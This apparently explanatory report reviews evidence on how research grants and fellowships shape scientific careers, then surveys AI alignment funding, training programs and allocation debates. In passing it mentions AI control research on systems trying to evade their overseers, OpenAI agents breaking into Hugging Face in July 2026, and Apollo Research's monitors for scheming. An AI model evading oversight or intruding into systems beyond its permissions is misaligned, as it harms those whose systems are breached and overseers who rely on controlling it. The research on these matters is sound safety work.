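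Simpler comparisons often make awards look more effective. NORC's *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows* (2015) reports that the National Science Foundation's graduate fellows published more and won more grants than applicants who received an honorable mention. Mathematica's *The NIH Undergraduate Scholarship Program* reports that scholarship winners were substantially more likely to progress toward research careers than finalists who didn't win. Judges in both programs had preferred the winners, so some of the gap reflects the winners' ability.

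Results from other countries are weaker. Benavente and colleagues (2012) found that Chile's national research grants increased the number of publications but not their quality. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russia's presidential grants to young medical scientists produced no additional articles or citations. The paper then combined the Russian results with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, and found a small positive effect. It attributed even this to scientists who already published a lot and whose output was rising anyway.

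Recent work has mostly followed the people who won awards. UVA School of Medicine's *Analysis Reveals Return on Investment From NIH Funding* (2025) reports how many internal medicine trainees with NIH postdoctoral fellowships later won more funding. Many found it hard to continue in research, but counting later awards does not isolate the effect of the fellowship.

### Funding people instead of projects

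The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, appoints scientists as "investigators" and lets them choose what to study. Appointments typically last five years, and the first review is lenient. An R01 grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop his project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, one of three in his application. He put almost all his effort into that project and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the resulting work.

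Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether such freedom produces better science. They compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, and who relied mainly on the NIH afterward. They could not use regression discontinuity because the Hughes judges do not give continuous scores and the runners-up are unknown.

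They estimated each scientist's probability p of becoming an investigator from factors such as career stage, NIH funding and earlier successful papers. In one method, they weighted each prize winner by p / (1 − p), so a winner with a 50 percent chance counted fully and one with a 10 percent chance counted about a ninth as much. They also compared changes in each scientist's output over time, to reduce the effect of permanent differences in talent.

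The study's preferred estimate is that the appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39 percent and papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The two groups published at similar rates for the first three years, and the gap opened only after four or five. Studies that follow scientists for only five years may therefore miss much of the benefit of flexible funding. Investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment, which suggests that they took more risks.

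Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have recognized risk-takers before this was evident from their publications. The investigators also had much more money and did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The program therefore looks like poor value by paper count, though it may be good value to someone who wants a few very influential papers.

Much of this research money also helped train people. The 73 investigators trained 83 scientists who later won early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90. Talented students probably sought out the Hughes laboratories, so the difference is not all due to better training.

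### Doctors who avoided the draft

During the Vietnam War, American doctors could meet their military obligation by joining the NIH's Associate Training Program and doing research for two or three years at its campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Many applicants had little interest in research and mainly wanted to avoid the war. This makes the program unusually useful for studying the effects of training, since most fellowships attract people who already want research careers.

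For *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (2019), Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness found index cards on the men who had reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975. They followed the careers of all 3,075 men, 1,929 of whom entered the program and 1,146 of whom did not, according to NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019). As in the Hughes study, they weighted the two groups to make them similar in earlier publications, medical school and other characteristics.

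Attending the program raised the chance that a doctor's first job would be mainly in research by about 17 percentage points, which created roughly 330 additional researchers. Attendees published about 68 percent more over their careers. They also did more studies that connected laboratory biology to disease, a difference that lasted for decades. Anthony Fauci, who attended and later led the government's infectious disease institute, said that otherwise he would probably be "practicing medicine right now on 69th Street and First Avenue."

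The main doubt is whether interviewers chose future researchers for qualities the index cards do not record. Azoulay and his co-authors think this unlikely, because unstructured interviews usually add little to a good résumé. The effect was also at least as large among the 60 percent of applicants who had published nothing. The researchers hoped to use the draft lottery, which assigned numbers at random, as a test, but a man's number did not predict whether he entered the program.

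These results are much stronger than those for ordinary postdoctoral fellowships, probably because of where the doctors trained. Many of the men the NIH turned away got research training elsewhere, and those it accepted spent only about six months longer in training overall. The study therefore compares an exceptional place to train with the alternatives of the time. The effect on publications was smaller toward the end of the period, probably because good research training was becoming available outside the NIH. The effect of the summer institutes in behavioral economics probably shrank for the same reason.

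The number of applicants depended heavily on the war. The program began with about 15 doctors in 1953 and had 229 at its peak in 1973. Once the draft effectively ended that year, the NIH could not fill its places, and by 1976 the program was down to 108 doctors.

### The Markey Trust's scholars and institutions

The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust gave more than $500 million for basic biomedical research over 15 years and then closed, as planned. It funded individuals and institutions, and its trustees asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, to evaluate both programs.

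Between 1985 and 1991 the trust chose 113 Markey Scholars. Each received $570,000 to more than $700,000, which covered up to three years as a postdoc and five years as a new professor. The National Academies' *Outcomes for the Markey Scholars* compares them with 63 unsuccessful candidates the judges ranked highly and 64 others they considered competitive. The table gives the main results. Tenure rates cover only those who worked at universities.

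| Outcome | Scholars | Top-ranked candidates | Competitive candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted and tenured | 100% | 63% | 57% |
| Mean articles in 14 years | 44.1 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Median articles in 14 years | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Citations per article | 86 | 55 | 43 |
| R01 grants in ten years | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Years to first R01 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The committee considered the program a success but could not separate the effect of the award from the effect of choosing good people. The two unsuccessful groups give some idea of how much selection matters. The top-ranked candidates won 0.6 more R01 grants each than the competitive ones, twice the gap between the Scholars and the top-ranked candidates. The award may have done more to speed up careers. Both unsuccessful groups took 5.6 years to win a first R01, regardless of how the judges had rated them, while the Scholars took 4.0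 years.

The comparison is also small, with publication data for only 32 top-ranked candidates, just two of them from the first year's competition. Most of the rejected candidates found other support, and 90 percent of the top-ranked ones said that lack of money had not cut their postdoctoral training short. One Scholar told interviewers that the group "would have done fine regardless." Others said that the award let them try riskier work, though very few reported changing the direction of their research.

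Institutions received four to five times as much as the Scholars. The trust gave more than $325 million to 92 recipients, according to the National Research Council's *Funding Biomedical Research Programs* (2006). Stanford received $12.6 million, which helped establish a department of developmental biology. Duke used $8 million in a reorganization of its medical sciences that created three new departments. The University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center received $2.3 million for the laboratory of Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before the grant began. Both had trained in the NIH program for young doctors.

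The National Academies' *Overview and Description Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust Research Program Grants Awards* also describes a grant that stalled. The University of Miami received $6.8 million in 1988, partly to recruit a new chairman for its biochemistry department. It had the money and laboratory space but could not find a chairman, so the rest of the project was on hold until 1995, when the university hired one along with five other professors.

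The evaluators used the Markey trust's archives, grantees' own accounts and visits to some of the institutions to judge the institutional grants. Grantees' progress reports varied greatly in what they covered. These sources don't show how similar departments fared without Markey's money, so the evaluations cannot establish whether the trust got more from its institutional grants or its Scholars.

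### When more money raises pay

If researchers are scarce, new research money may mainly raise their pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending had significantly raised American scientists' pay, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists responds slowly to higher pay. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates, which ignore the rise in pay, may overstate the effectiveness of research spending by 30 to 50 percent.

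The size of the problem depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage growth in the number of researchers when their pay rises by 1 percent. Suppose a field spends its whole budget on salaries. The budget then equals the number of researchers times their pay, so growth in the two must add up to roughly the growth in the budget. Since the number of researchers grows e times as fast as pay, a 10 percent larger budget increases headcount by about

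10e / (1 + e) percent.

At e = 0.2, headcount grows by 1.7 percent and pay by 8.3 percent. At e = 2, headcount grows by 6.7 percent and pay by 3.3 percent.

The economist Paul Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000) that the American government had done a lot to increase demand for scientists, through grants and tax credits, and too little to increase their number. He proposed fellowships that graduate students could take to the university of their choice, and payments to universities that trained more science undergraduates.

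The same model shows when training helps. If a program increases the number of people willing to work in the field at current pay by 10 percent, but the budget stays the same, headcount grows by about 10 / (1 + e) percent and pay falls by the same percentage.

| Elasticity of supply | 10% more research money: researchers | Pay | 10% more trained people: researchers | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.7% | +8.3% | +8.3% | −8.3% |
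| 1 | +5.0% | +5.0% | +5.0% | −5.0% |
| 2 | +6.7% | +3.3% | +3.3% | −3.3% |

In a field of 1,000 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year, a 10 percent budget increase costs $20 million a year. If the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay (e) is 0.2, the increase adds about 17 researchers, at $1.2 million a year each. If e is 2, it adds 67, at $300,000 a year each. Training 100 people at $138,000 each would cost $13.8 million once and add 83 researchers at e = 0.2 or 33 at e = 2.

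Training looks like the better use of money here, but adding researchers without increasing the budget lowers everyone's pay. If competing employers set the pay, it can't fall much, and the new researchers will not find jobs. Increasing both the budget and the number of trained people by 10 percent would raise headcount by 10 percent and leave pay unchanged.

Unlike in the model, money in real fields also goes to equipment and buildings, and the supply of researchers becomes more elastic over time as students notice better pay. Higher pay also does some good by keeping people from leaving.

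### The doubling of the NIH budget

The US government doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* compares biomedical postdocs with postdocs in other fields before and after the increase. The average time in their latest postdoc rose by about four months in biomedical fields and fell by about two months elsewhere. If biomedical fields would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others, the doubling lengthened the postdoc by about six months. Publications per person held roughly steady in biomedical fields but fell in the others.

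The money created more temporary posts than permanent ones. A research grant lets a professor hire postdocs and students at once, but a university creates a professorship only if it expects to be able to pay for it for decades. Laboratories could also recruit postdocs from abroad, so the number of junior researchers could rise fairly easily with funding. When the rapid growth ended, many of them were competing for too few permanent jobs. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* reports that longer postdocs are not associated with better academic placements. It also cites a study that found that biomedical scientists who took a postdoc earned less over their lifetimes than those who skipped it.

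American physicians did not respond to the boom in the same way. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, about 300 of them received NIH postdoctoral fellowships each year, but only 73 did in 2002, the fourth year of double-digit budget growth. *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020* attributes the decline to fewer applications. Physicians could earn more by treating patients.

Between February and August 2025, the NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and froze funding for another 1,534 projects, according to Fierce Healthcare's *NIH grant cuts hit women, early-career scientists the hardest* (2026). Graduate students, postdocs and assistant professors without tenure held 630 of the terminated grants. The analysis doesn't cover what happened to the research afterward. Economists may later be able to use these cuts to measure the effect of losing a grant, especially where the decision had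 little to do with the quality of the work.

### Why a new field may respond differently

A small field can draw people from neighboring fields, so its supply of researchers may respond more to funding than that of science as a whole. But Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) found that it took a substantial amount of money to get scientists to work on even a slightly different topic. Myers studied how scientists responded when the NIH invited applications on chosen topics, comparing the subject of each invitation with what they had already published. He also found that these targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

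If so, a funder of a new field will probably find its first recruits among people whose work is already close to the subject. Students have less to give up because they have not yet built a career on another topic, so training may be the better way to draw in people from more distant subjects. The best evidence for this is that the draft-era doctors kept their new style of research for decades. The Hughes investigators also changed direction somewhat, as the keywords on their papers before and after appointment overlapped about 10 percent less than those of the prize winners. In both programs, however, scientists entered or moved within fields that already had journals, laboratories and jobs.

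Research grants may also do more in a new field than Jacob and Lefgren's result suggests. The scientists they studied could turn to other funders after a rejection, while a scientist in a new field may have only one possible funder and abandon the subject if that funder rejects the application. Peter Ma and Darrell Irvine described a similar situation in biomedical engineering, where neither at first expected the NIH to fund him.

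Measuring a grant's effect would be difficult even if a foundation kept perfect records. Suppose the number of papers scientists publish in five years has a standard deviation of 10, and a grant adds one paper. By a common rule of thumb, a reliable test needs about 1,600 people in each group (16 × 10² / 1²), but the Whitaker Foundation's first fellowship competition had 122 applicants.

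## What alignment funders have paid for, and the results so far

The evidence on alignment grants is much weaker than the evidence on NIH grants. It consists mostly of grant records, programs' counts of their own alumni and a set of interviews. Much of it comes from organizations funded by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

### Donors and governments

In 2017 donors gave about $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave more than $400 million, and it plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder, and the guide's author used to work there and got the 2025 figure privately. These sums cover policy work and recruitment as well as alignment research.

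Governments have also begun funding alignment, and their money overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to a genealogy of the field based on 323 dated events between 2005 and June 2026. Those events include 79 grants worth $763.6 million, of which foundations and individual donors gave about $415 million, governments $339 million and companies $9 million.

For 2023, the finding depends largely on the £100 million (about $125 million) for the British taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, together gave about $88 million that year. But the £100 million was a budget for a government body with its own staff, and the genealogy counts it alongside grants that outside researchers had already received.

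The finding does not hold for 2025. Coefficient's $400 million that year was more than all the government funding recorded in the genealogy. Coefficient had not published that figure when the genealogy was compiled. Governments may have led for a year or two, but the field still depends mainly on one philanthropic funder.

In the genealogy, philosophy and long-range strategy made up 67 percent of the field's events before 2014 and 6 percent from 2024 on, while technical research rose to about 60 percent. The compiler warns that these counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched. Recorded funding for evaluations, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities, seems to have risen from nothing before 2024 to $96.7 million since, but about two thirds of that consists of the program budgets of new Canadian, Australian and European government bodies.

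### Research grants

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Later that year it gave about $7 million to 37 projects through an early competition for research grants. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million over two years to a new center at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit.

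In 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a $40 million call for proposals in technical AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, a single call can bring in 500 project proposals, which reviewers have to read.

Estimates of how much Open Philanthropy was already spending on this kind of research differ by a factor of four. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The genealogy's compiler found about $28 million for technical safety in the grants database, and Open Philanthropy's own figure was about $50 million. Any comparison of research with training depends on which total you use.

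AISI's Alignment Project is a competition nearly as large as Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. The UK government launched it in July 2025, with plans for research grants, cloud computing and venture investment. It began with over £15 million and reached £27 million as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

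| Award | Total | Projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | about $7 million | 37 | $190,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 | over $5 million | 11 | over $450,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | 60 | $600,000 |
| Coefficient's grant to Resolution, 2026 | $160 million | 1 | $160 million |

Several of the Alignment Project's grantees became known for work in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model toward safe behavior. Like Warren Weaver in the 1930s, AISI is paying established scientists to apply their methods to a new subject. Kyle Myers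 found that scientists need a lot of money to change topics even slightly, which may justify grants of this size.

The larger risk is that these scientists will go back to their old subjects when the money ends. Many of Weaver's grantees received support for decades, and Sloan funded indoor microbiology for fifteen years. AISI had planned to open a second round of the Alignment Project in the summer. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it has since closed applications and is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. It is also too early to judge the project's papers. Sloan's grantees usually published two or three years after doing the research, and at that pace most of the project's results would appear in 2028 or later.

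Resolution's $160 million grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The base grant includes a small budget for funding other researchers. Coefficient evidently added the hiring condition because it doubted that even a well-funded team could quickly find enough good people.

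Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was AISI's chief scientist when the institute launched the Alignment Project. The grant therefore gave an experienced researcher a much larger budget but did not add a new researcher to the field. Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for top talent. This may bring in people from AI companies, but when two grantees compete for the same researcher, the money only raises that researcher's pay. Austan Goolsbee found that much of American federal research spending had the same effect.

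### Money from AI companies

Companies have mostly given modest sums to outside alignment researchers. OpenAI put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project (OpenAI, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*), about a fifth of the project's first round. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, runs the AI Safety Fund, which gave $4 million in 2024 and more than $5 million to 11 grantees in 2025. Only part of the 2025 money was for alignment, because that round also covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and synthetic content (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

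Some grants come as credits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the lab's own service, to support safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The credits can't pay salaries, so they are useful to researchers who already have jobs but can't fund new positions.

The OpenAI Foundation is giving $50 million to 163 American nonprofits for community services, culture and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). This is the biggest recent gift from a company's foundation, and it is larger than the Alignment Project's whole first round. It has little to do with alignment, but someone tallying AI philanthropy could easily count it by mistake.

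People who have grown rich from AI may give much larger sums. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public. Only a fraction of the money would go to AI safety, but 5 percent would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient plans to spend in 2026.

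Money from this source could also disappear quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted cited a chatbot's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's older donors have also invested heavily in AI, so their giving could fall at the same time. Another reply was that alignment money might matter less if AI progress had stalled.

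AI safety lost a major donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which got its money from the exchange, had given at least $18.7 million to the field between February and August that year. Some recipients had to return their grants.

### How the money divides between research and training

Coefficient does not publish how much of its funding goes to research and how much to training. It does label its grants, and Longterm Wiki has a copy of the records. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists about $1.04 million in 2025 for ARENA, a course in machine-learning engineering, under "capacity building." Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* lists $1.25 million over two years for a research group under risks from advanced AI. Totaling the grants by label would not give the split, because the capacity-building program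 also covers other catastrophic risks and research organizations train their own junior staff.

The genealogy classes $326.1 million, or 43 percent of its itemized grants, as "field-building." Without the £100 million British taskforce, the share falls to about 31 percent. The category also includes funds that pass money on to others, some of whom do research, so the share for training in the strict sense must be lower still, though nobody can tell by how much.

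Other funders are easier to classify because they run separate programs. The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund give project grants. OpenAI and several of its competitors give grants and also run fellowships.

### What the research grants produced

The genealogy's keyword search, which counts each paper once, found 351 AI safety papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. Grants to alignment researchers cannot explain much of this growth. For interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it computes an answer, the genealogy lists 657 papers from 2025 but only $1.04 million in grants specifically for it across all years. That is less than $1,600 per 2025 paper, even if all of it had gone to those papers. Companies, universities, fellowships and unrestricted grants must have paid for most of the work.

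The most widely used result of alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described it for large neural networks in 2017. The method now helps train commercial chatbots. Papers on it and related techniques rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Open Philanthropy's $30 million reached OpenAI about three months before the 2017 paper, so it can hardly have caused the result. Because the method made chatbots much more useful, AI companies had good reason to develop it without philanthropic help.

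Redwood Research is a better case for research grants. It started in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave it $25.4 million over three years, with another $6.6 million from the FTX fund. By 2023 it had used this funding to work out an agenda called AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to evade its overseers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, the new name of Open Philanthropy, so it still depends on its first funder.

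The Alignment Research Center has also had a lasting effect through METR, an independent evaluator that began as the center's team for testing models for dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours lists METR's best-known chart, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, among the field's most influential work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that started in 2022, looks more independent than Redwood because it has several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). It aims to achieve three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, though it may be hard to verify whether its results qualify.

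Several alignment teams have closed or changed direction. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, closed in April 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the mathematics of idealized agents, turned to communications and policy in the same year. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new alignment team, then dissolved the team within a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that the company later dissolved a group that worked on readiness for more advanced AI.

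These cases are not enough to calculate a success rate, because nobody has tracked every grant from a single year and recorded its outcome. The 37 projects from 2015 would be a good set to start with.

### Doctoral fellowships, courses and mentored research

Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students in machine learning in 2018, when it committed about $1.1 million over five years to seven of them. That was roughly $160,000 each, close to the average research grant in 2015. The students already had places in doctoral programs, so the fellowship could influence what they studied but probably had little effect on whether they became researchers.

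BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses on AI safety to much larger groups. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot and MATS, a program in which newcomers do research under an established mentor, with making the field's growth possible. This is plausible, but some people may take a short course out of curiosity or because they have already decided to enter the field, so you can't tell from a count of graduates how many changed careers because of the course.

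MATS began as a ten-week program with an optional four-month extension. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that about half of the technical research MATS supports is basic and half applied. Mentors choose their own fellows, mostly people who can carry out an existing agenda. Kidd thought researchers who start new agendas need 12 to 24 months to develop, so he gave $25,000 of regranting money to PIBBSS, a program that brings experienced academics from other disciplines into AI safety.

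Adam Shai, a PIBBSS researcher, developed a way of studying models that draws on computational mechanics, a branch of physics. But Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024, was not entirely happy with its research after two years. She thought some of the theories were intriguing but made no progress because nobody could test them, and she wanted some fellows to work on real systems.

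Company fellowships, like MATS, pay people a stipend to do research while they learn. OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, and expects each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. Anthropic offers funding, mentors and computing power to independent researchers, who usually publish their results, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

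Some trainees have founded organizations that then won research money. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, grew out of MATS and later received an AI Safety Fund grant to build monitors for scheming. Without MATS, Apollo might not have existed. But research money also paid the salaries of many of the mentors who trained its founders.

### The 80 percent figure

MATS reports that 80 percent of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10 percent founded organizations in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, treats 80 percent as a likely upper limit for fellowships in general. MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows better than other programs do. Chris Clay found a similar figure across several programs but gave reasons to doubt it.

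The figure has the same weakness as Hartford's report that 97 percent of its geriatrics scholars stayed in the field. The mentors pick people who already want to work on AI safety and are good at research, many of whom would have entered the field without MATS. In a 2024 report cited in the review, MATS found that it had a significant counterfactual effect, but it was assessing itself.

The value of a fellowship program depends heavily on how many fellows would have gone into AI safety without it. Suppose a fellowship costs $50,000 per person and 80 of every 100 fellows take jobs in AI safety. If 65 would have done so anyway, the program adds 15 workers at about $333,000 each. If only 40 would have, it adds 40 workers at $125,000 each.

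A program could measure this by following applicants it narrowly rejected, as Jacob and Lefgren did with the NIH's. Detecting an effect on papers takes around 1,600 scientists in each group, but whether someone works in the field is a yes-or-no outcome with a potentially large effect, so the samples can be much smaller. With about 70 percent of people entering the field and an effect of 15 percentage points, the same rule of thumb gives

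16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.15² ≈ 150

people in each group. MATS could reach that number by pooling a few cohorts. Since its mentors choose separately, each fellow would need comparing with the same mentor's runners-up.

According to the review, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Both figures come from the author's own research, which was unpublished when the review appeared, and the author had been in the field for four months. The 2026 estimate was made in the spring, before most of these fellows had finished, and may count people twice if they complete two programs.

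Low acceptance rates also exaggerate how many people the field turns away. If 2,000 people all apply to the same 20 programs, each with 50 places, every program accepts 2.5 percent of its applicants, yet 1,000 people, or half, can get a place somewhere. The review gives a better reason to worry about lost talent, which is that programs with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each one. It also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so extra money for places would not automatically produce more fellows.

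The Alignment Project funded about 7 percent of its applicants, a higher share than many fellowships accept. Applying for a fellowship takes far less work than planning a project with a budget, so these rates don't show whether funding newcomers or research projects is better value.

### The shortage of supervisors

If 80 percent of 2,250 new fellows took jobs in the field, employers would have to hire 1,800 people within about a year. The field had just over a thousand full-time workers in 2025, so its workforce would nearly triple. At five juniors to each experienced researcher, the new hires would need 360 supervisors. The 80 percent figure comes from earlier, smaller cohorts, and it may well fall as more people finish.

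In the last quarter of 2025, before this wave arrived, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Its main finding was that organizations already had too few senior people who could supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision suffers, even when there is money to hire more.

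Employers look for people who can work alone from the start. They trust a recommendation from a researcher they know much more than grades, interviews or publications, because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't spare. Fellowships matter so much for hiring because a mentor who has watched someone work for three months can tell an employer things that no application shows. Several employers thought even three months was too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but leave little time for research.

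The interviews are limited evidence. John Teichman of MATS conducted all of them and analyzed them alone, and he calls the result a synthesis of impressions. Most were about technical work, so the findings on policy jobs come from only a few conversations. MATS was also seeking donations for its next program, so it had an interest in the answers. But the central finding is unflattering to a program that trains juniors, which makes it more believable. BlueDot's research found the same shortage.

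Mentors are one constraint, but some of the larger employers interviewed had room for more people and could not get approval to hire them. The jobs that turn safety research into working products require years of industry experience, so AI companies mostly fill them with their own engineers, and a fellowship is poor preparation for them. Teams also expect to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years as AI takes over routine work.

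Graduates therefore struggle to find work while some jobs stay open. Nearly half of the positions at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, according to an analysis cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, but few programs teach them. Research managers and heads of operations are also scarce. Openings for generalists can draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements. Garg spent several months applying for short-term research jobs in the field, mostly without success, and then surveyed the projects on offer at four programs in December 2026 for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*.

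Funders have a similar shortage of grantmakers. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and Muehlhauser, now a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours' readers that hiring one fewer usually means the money goes unspent for another year. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, grew from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient's technical team tripled.

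## Arguments over how alignment money should be split

People disagree about what alignment funders should fund next, given the shortage of supervisors. Some want programs that train managers as well as researchers, or grants that bring in senior scientists from other fields. Others would rather pay for finished results, new organizations or computing. Most have made their case in blog posts and forum threads, and several run organizations that could receive some of the money.

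### Managers and generalists

Christopher Clay argues that the talent pipeline favors researchers too heavily. After a selective fellowship for pre-university students, he spent six months applying for others without success. He then talked to people across the field, and most agreed that research was not the scarcest skill. A survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that has supplied many of the field's donors and staff, had ranked leadership, policy expertise and media work as the scarcest. Yet Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for people who did not want to do research, and each of those three accepted at most 2 percent of applicants.

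His best point is that a research fellowship will reject someone at the 94th percentile of research ability who might be at the 99th percentile in government work or advocacy. Those who get in are the most likely to stay in the field, and some later run organizations, where they may be relying on their second-best skill.

One experienced hiring manager replied that a former researcher would still be a better choice for a senior management job than someone with a business degree and years of management experience at a technology company. The manager argued that researchers can learn to manage adequately on the job, but few career managers will learn enough of the technical subject to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught mathematics to nontechnical staff who all dropped out. This is a good argument when hiring people to lead research teams, but it matters much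 less for recruiters, conference organizers and press officers.

In 2026 Kairos, which runs AI safety training programs, and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, announced a residency of about three months for generalists. They estimated that fellowships for non-researchers would produce about 300 people that year, compared with at least 2,000 from research fellowships. They planned for 15 to 30 residents, each with a budget to run a project such as a conference or a small grants program. They hoped to place most of the residents looking for jobs within a year, so it won't be clear whether the residency worked until the summer of 2027.

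### Senior scientists from other fields

*Industrializing a small field*, a post from August 2026, argues that alignment funders should go out and recruit researchers instead of waiting for applications. Its model is Vannevar Bush, who won President Roosevelt's backing for wartime research and then personally recruited a few academic leaders, who brought in other physicists. Research on verifying what AI developers are doing, for example, borrows the idea of a "covert adversary," an opponent who cheats only when unlikely to get caught, from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. The post reports finding no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered them money to continue.

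A senior scientist who moves into alignment brings a laboratory and students, and can supervise them without taking time from the field's few mentors. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and reported that many researchers had already switched and done useful work. The British Alignment Project has also funded cryptographers.

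The wartime comparison is weaker than it looks because Bush had the president's authority, a war and physicists who were eager to help, while a foundation has only money. Kyle Myers found that scientists want a lot of money to change topics even slightly. Recruiting them one at a time, as Weaver's officers did by traveling constantly, also takes knowledgeable grantmakers, and the alignment field has only a few dozen.

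### Paying for results

Boyd Kane proposed research bounties to make use of the people whom fellowships turn away. Anthropic, for example, chose 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications, and fellowships grow slowly because every fellow needs a mentor. With a bounty, an established researcher would post a question on a public website, an organization would offer money for the answer, and anyone could try to win it. A $10,000 bounty would also assure a newcomer that someone knowledgeable thought the question worth several months of work.

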